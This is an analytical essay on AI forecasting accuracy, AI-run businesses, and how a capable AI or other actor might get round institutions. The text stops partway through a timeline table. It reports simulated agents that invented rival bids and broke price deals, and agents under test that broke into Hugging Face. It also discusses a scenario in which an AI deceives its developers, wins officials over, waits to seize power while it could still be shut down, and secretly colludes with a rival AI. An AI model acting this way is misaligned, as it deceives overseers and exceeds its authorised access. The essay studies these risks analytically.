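Small advantages can also add up without any grand plan. Someone who bets the same small sum at even odds and wins 51% of the time has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets, and about 98% after 10,000. One founder of Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recounts asking him whether he could multiply his money by the same factor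 again. He said no, because his AI had already made the easy profits and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. He is also an extreme case, and the news does not cover people who tried the same thing and lost their money.

AI systems can also win by doing more work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster now thinks judgment matters less than it seemed to, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast, whereas human superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week. At $8 a forecast, an actor could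 examine hundreds of possible obstacles to a plan instead of three or four.

More work of this kind improves a forecast only up to the limit of what anyone can know. Adding forecasters soon stops helping. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, combining two to ten of the best AI systems gave better results than using the best one alone, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because each added system was weaker than the last.

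Finally, Barak and Edelman assume the humans have short-term AI about as good as their opponent's. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, at the expense of ordinary investors who cannot afford them. He also worries that Russia or China might have better systems, as he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The visible gap between systems is small so far. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), another post on Alexander's blog, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. But a state or company could keep a better system secret.

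### AI against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction that tests part of this view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they are most confident of this when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the limit.

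Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to perfect human forecasting. AI as Normal Technology replies that human ability consists largely of using tools, including AI. It accepts that better polls and training can lower the limit, but does not regard forecasting as similar to chess, where enormous computation gives machines a decisive advantage. Its prediction is separate from Barak and Edelman's argument, since AI could beat people at forecasting the next four months and still have no advantage at forecasting the next ten years.

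The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions per round, half from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues, reported that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled the superforecasters.

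By July 2026 several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The difference between its overall accuracy and theirs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

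The superforecasters in this comparison gave their answers in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to the comparison on those grounds. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human superforecasting, but trials do show that teams of forecasters beat individuals. The paper also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

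*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, followed this up by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that the forecasters could see. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did worse than copying the price would have, and none demonstrably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also had the prices, came closest to beating them. Parity on market questions therefore means that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters both add little information to the market price.

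Metaculus gets fresh human forecasts for each tournament and hides them from the AI systems. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score against the professionals for every tournament so far, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

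| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in spring, but only four did in summer.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Forecasters on Metaculus had given AI a 15% chance of winning that cup. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition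 matches.

Forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup gave some support to the idea of a common limit. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. But their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% to +10%, so systems with nearly the same forecasts can make decisions of very different quality.

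Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no fair test shows AI clearly ahead of a trained human team. But the AI team went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year, and two close tournaments cannot show whether it has stopped improving or is about to overtake the human team.

These tests also leave out much of what a strategist needs. A planner has to know what will happen if they sue a regulator or cut a price. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Long-range forecasts are also mostly untested. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved by April 2026 were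 those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that human judgment is still better for forecasts years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

### AI systems that run businesses

The nearest thing to a trial of an AI chief executive has been a vending machine business in a newspaper's offices. The company Andon Labs put one AI agent in charge of the machine and made another the venture's chief executive. Futurism reported that the agents started with $1,000 and lost it after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

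Andon Labs also runs simulated businesses, where results have improved quickly. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and each model's score is its average over five runs. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent and some deliveries arrive late, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version in 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Scores from this version may not be comparable with those of agents working alone.

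This does undermine one of Barak and Edelman's supporting arguments. They expected training for long tasks to be hard, because a system rewarded only at the end of a task learns little if most attempts fail along the way. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task would succeed. Yet current models can keep a small business going for a simulated year.

But staying coherent for a year is not evidence of deep strategy. Claude Opus 5 made up rival bids to use on suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Both tricks pay off within days and need no long forecast. Barak and Edelman could fairly say their theory predicts that AI will be good at such tactics. Neither the kiosk nor the simulation included a person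 with equally good AI advisers, the rival that matters to their theory.

### Results that would settle it

Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires a live contest on geopolitical questions between AI systems and fresh teams of trained forecasters, who may talk, update and use simple tools. Either both sides should see the market price or neither should. The contest also needs many more questions than the 99 used in spring 2026, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. The organisers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as "meaningfully" better. One demanding standard would be the gap that Mellers found among people, which would require AI to forecast 300 days ahead as well as the human team does 60 days ahead. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive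 answer by mid-2028.

Testing Barak and Edelman's argument requires comparing AI with AI-assisted people at several forecasting horizons. They would be right about forecasting if AI won by a wide margin at one month, a smaller one at a year and none at five years, and wrong if the margin held or grew. Strategy games offer a less realistic test, but a quicker one than waiting five years for each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, to study conditional forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. Researchers could have AI-only teams play human-led teams with the same AI advisers, varying the length of the games and the time limit per move. If the AI-only teams won the long games even when the human leaders had ample time to decide, the likely reason would be better planning, but if they won only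 when moves were rushed, their advantage would be speed.

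## The view that a capable enough actor gets round institutions

Barak and Edelman ask how well an actor could plan if the world's rules stayed roughly the same. People who expect faster change answer that a capable actor can alter the rules. Legislatures can amend laws, companies can move abroad, and a chief executive can replace an employee who refuses an order. On this view, the long waits used in Amdahl's law describe today's actors, and a much more capable one would face shorter waits.

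### Limits that hold at first

Amodei holds the moderate version of this view. His company sells AI systems and gains if people expect a lot from them, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. But his 2024 essay also discusses at length what would slow AI down.

He assumes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five factors limit what it could achieve, and he thinks some of them would give way over time:

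| Limiting factor | Example | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Lack of data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more accelerator results | New instruments, such as a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Almost none for chaos; better measurement helps in biology |
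| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, habits, governments | Better-run trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | None |

Amodei expects that these factors will heavily limit AI at first, but that AI will work around more and more of them over time. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because the same factors limit what the extra intelligence can do.

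Amodei's best-known estimate is that such AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the wait for experiments. Biologists had also known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it, though they may have spent some of those years acquiring other knowledge they needed first. Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

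A discovery still has to pass clinical trials. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He assumes each drug takes about one year from start to finish, which allows five to ten successive attempts in the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers. If each attempt took five years, there would be time for only one or two. His forecast for medicine therefore relies on drugs with large, quickly visible effects, and it is less convincing for treatments against ageing, a process he concedes takes decades.

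Amodei is less confident about economic growth and politics, where more depends on people. He notes that most people eventually adopt a technology when the choice is their own, and that the technologies society has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. He also thinks the pace he describes is about as fast as society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would not want to break laws or harm people, so some human constraints hold because the actor respects them. An actor without such scruples would be limited only by institutions that can notice what it is doing and stop it. Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he discusses its dangers.

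### Stronger versions

In a forum discussion of the essay, *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get round most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating present delays as permanent, but one step on the critical path that is hard to speed up or avoid is still enough to delay an actor.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) goes much further, arguing that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI, even though nobody can say in advance how. Similarly, a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a strong engine without predicting any of its moves. The comparison makes it unreasonable to demand a detailed account of how the AI would win before taking the danger seriously. It is less helpful for judging speed, because the beginner can be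 sure of losing without knowing how long the game will take. Chess also has no equivalent of real-world delays such as a four-year wait for a power transformer.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind are more cautious about what superintelligence could do. In *From AGI to ASI*, they write that even AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or restore the climate. They leave legal and regulatory constraints out of their analysis, so their caution is mostly about technology.

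Narayanan and Kapoor point to fields such as criminal justice and hospital care, where institutions still prefer decades-old statistical methods. In a reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander argues that they looked at the most careful adopters of AI. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting sepsis needs meetings, contracts, IT specialists and training, whereas a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

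These figures show that a general-purpose tool can spread through a profession before the profession's institutions have decided anything about it, but they don't show that the institutions have changed. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is an example of early adoption without adaptation, because the doctor still works with the same number of hospital beds and under the same liability rules.

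Alexander replies that most of the economy can lag without slowing the changes he cares about, because those depend on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800m with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than his group's scenario had assumed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a gap if military competition makes governments hurry. Alexander concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

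The claim that the boldest adopters set the pace is true where they can act alone and their rivals have to follow or lose business. But the most cautious party sets the pace when a change needs everyone's agreement, as a new air traffic control system does.

An actor facing a slow institution could persuade it to move faster, go elsewhere, act before it responds, or replace the people the institution depends on. Arguments for fast change rely on all four routes, usually without distinguishing them, but each route can fail for different reasons.

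### Making the gatekeeper want the change

Persuasion works if the people who can refuse would gain from agreeing, or come to believe they would. The most benign example is Amodei's very effective drug, which regulators have good reason to approve quickly.

In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the leading American AI company has evidence that its best system is working against it. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government creates a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee could stop using the system, but votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The system's successor then wins over officials by being extremely useful to them and by trading favours.

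The scenario expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it wanted, and says the plot would still work if the system lobbied only as well as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The committee's members are persuaded mostly by a fear they already had. This makes the story more believable, but it also means the institution fails through a bad decision it was free not to make. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and in a second ending the project slows down. The vote is invented, so it is evidence only of what the writers find plausible.

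Persuasion fails when gatekeepers want incompatible things, because an offer that wins over one loses another. It also fails when the person persuaded cannot deliver. A minister may favour a project that a court can still stop or a successor can cancel. Officials may also discount a system's advice if its owner stands to profit from it, and the people who would lose from a change can hire their own lobbyists.

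### Choosing a willing jurisdiction or a new organisation

An actor that cannot persuade one government can approach others, and may need only one to agree. A project that needs all of twenty approvals, each with a 95% chance of being granted, has a 36% chance of success. If a project needs just one of fifty jurisdictions to agree, its chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even when each has only a 5% chance of agreeing.

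Jurisdictions are not independent, because many copy the same large regulators or depend on the same allies. A government that agrees may lack the power supply, skilled workers or chips that the project needs. This route also requires the results to be usable in other countries. A company can test a drug wherever the rules are lightest, but it still needs approval in the countries where it wants to sell. Amodei's suggestion of new jurisdictions for clinical trials faces this problem unless other regulators accept the trials' results.

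In AI 2027, governments themselves waive the rules. By 2028, the US and China each fear that the other will build better weapons, and both create special economic zones where AI directs factory construction and "red tape is waived". By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month, a rate that assumes extraordinarily fast industrial growth. New medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration, faster than ever but "excruciatingly" slowly. Some institutions therefore still set the pace in the scenario, and its argument for waived rules applies mainly to whatever a government thinks it needs to avoid losing a war.

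Competition can have this effect even if neither government wants to waive its rules. If each would keep its rules as long as it could be sure the other was doing the same, an agreement that both can verify would remove the reason to waive them. If each would rather waive its rules whatever the other does, the agreement also needs penalties for breaking it. The AI Futures Project has since proposed an agreement of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which gives Alexander's own opinion of the plan, describes its central element as a joint American and Chinese system for regulating AI. In that account, the US wants the system because it realises that it has no control while the race continues. If the two countries with the most advanced AI adopted such a system, an actor looking for a lenient government would have far fewer useful places to go.

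A new organisation, like a new jurisdiction, can let an actor get round existing institutions. A firm founded around AI has no old departments to reorganise and no staff to retrain. It may still need a licence, insurance and customers who trust it, and established firms often have a long head start on all three. This route is therefore easiest in new and lightly regulated markets.

### Moving before the institution responds

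An actor can also try to make a change before the institution can stop it, and so force it to accept the result. Speed alone is not enough, because an institution that can easily undo the change loses little by responding late.

The doctors who use ChatGPT adopted it before most hospitals could write a policy. It is less clear whether hospitals could easily undo this. A hospital can block a website in an afternoon, but it may not want to once its staff rely on it. This reliance probably protects popular AI products better than any legal argument, but it takes time to build.

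In AI 2027, the whole problem plays out over a few months. Worried researchers tell the oversight committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, so any ordinary inquiry would report on a system that had already been replaced. Yet at the end of 2027, the AI still avoids openly seizing power, because people could probably switch it off, and chooses instead to spend months gaining trust and making itself indispensable. The scenario suggests that even an actor much faster than its opponents has to be careful while they can stop it with a single decision.

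Physical work makes it harder to finish a change before an institution responds, because a factory takes time to build and everyone can see it. Institutions can also halt a change before deciding what to do about it, as a court does with a temporary injunction. An actor that thinks a hundred times as fast gains little from its speed if a judge can order a halt on the first day and take a year over the ruling. An actor is therefore most likely to finish before an institution can stop it when the change happens mostly in software, few outsiders know about it, and no official has the power to order a pause.

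### Replacing the people whose cooperation was needed

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that every institution consists of people who can refuse to do their part. Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and this dependence spreads power through a society even if its constitution does not. If AI systems and robots could do all of this work, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the new ruler could later discard even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

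The three consider this possible in established democracies, and think the danger comes mostly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three risk factors and propose safeguards against each:

| Risk factor | What changes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Machines obey orders that human staff might refuse | Rules that AI must follow the law; several suppliers of military AI; no single person in command of enough of it to stage a coup |
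| Secret loyalties | Systems appear to serve the public but covertly serve a small group | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security that holds even against senior executives |
| Exclusive access | A few people have far better AI for strategy, persuasion and cyber operations than anyone else | Sharing of capabilities and information with several independent bodies; government oversight of AI companies |

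Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But no one can remove all of them unilaterally, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

The argument applies only if AI surpasses top human experts and, for physical work, robots can fully replace soldiers and labourers. AI workers and secretly loyal systems become dangerous only once governments or armies use them, which those institutions have to approve and pay for. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, armies and ministries will have decades to notice the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect competition between states to rush adoption, and they also worry about a popular leader who pushes AI through the government over public objections.

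The last few human officials could still block a coup by refusing to do the essential tasks they keep. But a small group is much easier to win over than a large one, so much of the protection is lost long before machines replace everyone. Suppose a leader needs twenty people to go along with an order, and each is independently willing with a probability of 80%. The chance that all twenty agree is about 1%. If machines replace seventeen of them, the chance that the remaining three all agree is 51%.

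Replacing people fails if the machines refuse unlawful orders, so much depends on how developers train them. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make government AI follow the law, but warns that a military system might be instructed to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. Replacement also fails if no one person controls enough of the machines, or if the machines depend on repairs, power and parts from people who can still refuse. History can show how much cooperation past seizures of power needed, but no past ruler had a workforce of machines, so it is no guide to how well machines would substitute for that cooperation.

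### When the other side has AI too

All four routes look harder if other actors also have advanced AI. Regulators could use it to read applications, courts to search evidence and auditors to look for secret loyalties. Rival companies and opposition parties would have it as well. An institution with a veto also doesn't need a better strategy than the applicant's, because it can withhold approval until it understands the request.

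AI Futures Project replies that defenders cannot rely on AI that does not share their aims. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal with each other at the expense of both countries. Such a deal would defeat almost any defence, but it requires both systems to have the wrong goals, hide them successfully and trust each other enough to cooperate.

A more general reply is that access to AI may be unequal. AI development is already concentrated in a few organisations, and the people who run them could keep the best systems for themselves, citing security. If AI then sped up AI research, the leader's advantage could grow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares a decisive lead to being the only country with nuclear weapons and the willingness to use them. The willingness matters because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949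 and still could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

Unequal access to AI can be dangerous even if the AI never goes rogue. In an alternative ending of AI 2027, the AI stays obedient to a small committee of company leaders and government officials, and the committee ends up in control. Things turn out well because the committee happens to use its power mostly for good.

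Falling computing costs could limit how long a company keeps an AI lead over a regulator. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls to a quarter every year. A job that costs $1bn today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, a regulator with a sixty-fourth of a company's budget could afford the same capability three years later, and one with a thousandth of the budget about five years later. This assumes that the regulator can obtain the model or an equivalent, which the company might prevent by keeping its methods secret. A three-year delay would hardly matter in a dispute over a power line that takes ten years to build. In a contest that lasts a few months, the regulator would in effect have no comparable AI unless someone had given it access beforehand.

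## The view that slow institutions hold back benefits and responses more than harms

Proponents of this view accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow institutions, but they point out that the budgets, approvals and retraining that delay hospitals and ministries don't delay a criminal with a laptop. Slow institutions would then delay AI's benefits and society's response to its harms, without delaying many of the harms themselves. A regulator that gets comparable AI three years after a company does has a problem only if the harm it is supposed to prevent can happen in the meantime, and proponents think it often can.

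### Why one failure can be enough

A new medicine helps patients only if somebody discovers it, a trial shows that it works, a regulator approves it, a factory makes it and doctors prescribe it. Causing harm can take only one weakness in a defense, as when a burglar finds an unlocked window.

The formula for a chain of approvals also applies to an attacker who needs only one defence to fail. If n independent defences each hold with probability q, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − qⁿ. With twenty defences that each fail 5% of the time, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing it to 5% would require defences that each fail only about once in 390 times. Repeated attempts have the same effect. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so AI that makes attempts easy to repeat can be dangerous even if each one is unlikely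 to succeed.

Jones draws a similar conclusion from his work on weak links, which slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can be very costly. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The growth formula from his work with Tonetti shows how lopsided the effect can be. If software makes up 2% of output, σ is 0.5 and the supply of software falls to 1/k of its old level, total output falls to 1/(0.98 + 0.02k) of its old level:

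| Supply of software | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Half | −2% |
| A tenth | −15% |
| A hundredth | −66% |

Jones and Tonetti built the formula to study growth over decades, so these figures for a sudden loss are only illustrative. They also hold only if the loss lasts. A 66% fall in output would reduce the year's total by about 1.3% if it lasted a week and by about 17% if it lasted three months. The speed of repairs can therefore matter as much as whether the attack succeeds.

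### When the sum misleads

The 64% figure applies to twenty separate entry points. Many defences are layered, so an attacker has to get through every layer. If three independent layers each fail 5% of the time, an attacker gets through once in 8,000 attempts on average. If a building has twenty entrances, each protected by three such layers, the chance that an attacker can get through at least one is still only 0.25%.

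Real layers often share weaknesses, for example because they run the same software. If one flaw has a 1% chance of defeating all three layers at each entrance, the risk for the whole building rises from 0.25% to about 18%. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly help.

Some attacks also require many steps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. If an attack needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has an 11% chance of success. If AI made three of the steps certain, this would rise to 21%. If better screening of orders for biological materials then cut one of the remaining steps to 50%, it would fall back to 13%. Defenders can therefore offset much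 of what AI adds at some steps by making another step harder, although the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises if several groups try.

The asymmetry is strongest for harms that a few people can cause to many separate targets, mostly with software. It is much weaker for coups and wars, which need budgets, equipment and many people's cooperation, so slow institutions can hold them back too.

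### Resilience, and who has to build it

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but their case about misuse never depended on slow adoption. They argue that the speed of diffusion determines how soon AI affects jobs, while the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They propose countering misuse with resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

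Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was a rough time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

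They prefer resilience to keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands (nonproliferation), because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They also distrust emergency restrictions. The US government once controlled the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. People who make the argument from asymmetry tend to overlook that slow institutions can hold back bad responses as well as good ones.

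Resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy for fast attackers, depends on the slow process they describe elsewhere. They acknowledge that a legislature has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and firms have to act on the warnings they receive. They think decades of accumulated veto points have weakened the American government's ability to do this. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

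This does less damage than the formula for a chain of approvals suggests, because not all of these decisions have to succeed. A hospital that repairs its systems is safer even if the next hospital does nothing. But attackers can choose the weakest hospital, so partial progress moves some of the harm to other hospitals instead of preventing it. Partial success helps less with nonproliferation, because one leaked model can be enough to defeat it.

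### Decisions that arrive faster than anyone can deliberate

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the worry from attacks to political decisions in general. They expect AI to match the research of all human scientists within a decade or two, and then to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

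If everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions would not accelerate with the technology. In the second version of their thought experiment, the century takes its normal length, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast accounts for discoveries getting harder and researchers duplicating each other's work. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires about a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort, or nearly ten-million-fold over ten years. Slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below that growth.

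An obvious objection seems to be that some fields will stay slow and hold back overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. This is doubtful as a claim about economic output, because the economy needs its slow tasks too. The reply is much stronger when applied to decisions, because a government faces a hard choice as soon as one field produces something dangerous, however little the other fields have progressed.

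If one such choice arises every two years and a legislature takes two years to settle each, it settles all five that arise in a decade. If they arise ten times as often, a legislature that has doubled its speed settles only ten of the fifty.

The weakest part of the argument is the size of the acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. In their model, it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think it has been increasing lately. This counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's most aggressive scenario, at least for now. It does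 not rule out their conservative scenario, which has no such feedback loop but still requires AI to match human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments could leave some hard choices until they have superintelligent advisers, but that other problems will arise before such advisers exist. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate however good the advice is, and some agreements are possible only early. For example, the US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but whichever country won the race would no longer have a reason to share. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that the capacity to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists. If building this capacity takes five years and unmistakable evidence comes two years before governments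 need it, they have to start three years before that evidence.

### A window that may close

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies what happens if governments wait too long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, starts from a plan for restraining AI development. States would ban training runs above a limit on computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect each other. He then lists fifteen developments that could make the plan harder or impossible, and judges whether anyone could reverse them:

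| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Developers find ways to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods | Training spread over many sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help | | |
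| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

Dangerous models are the hardest case because they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it.

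More efficient algorithms would weaken the limit on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model now needed 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest unmonitored cluster has, that margin would last more than eight years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Governments cannot know how long they have because the range is so wide, and Barnett thinks they may recognize the points of no return only after passing them. He recommends acting early with measures that he thinks impose little burden, such as tracking where chips are and limiting direct sales to small buyers, though the small buyers may disagree about the burden.

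Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a plan could work. They see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to the need for enriched uranium, which made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Barnett points to chips, because a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced ones. Access to chips limits who can train the next leading model, but it hardly limits who can run a model that is already public. Barnett's plan might delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by years if they first appear in models that only the largest clusters can train, but if downloadable models already have them, resilience is the only one of the two remedies left.

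### How long responses took in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to the evaluation group METR (August 2026). The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from reports by Fortune and Axios:

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
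|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
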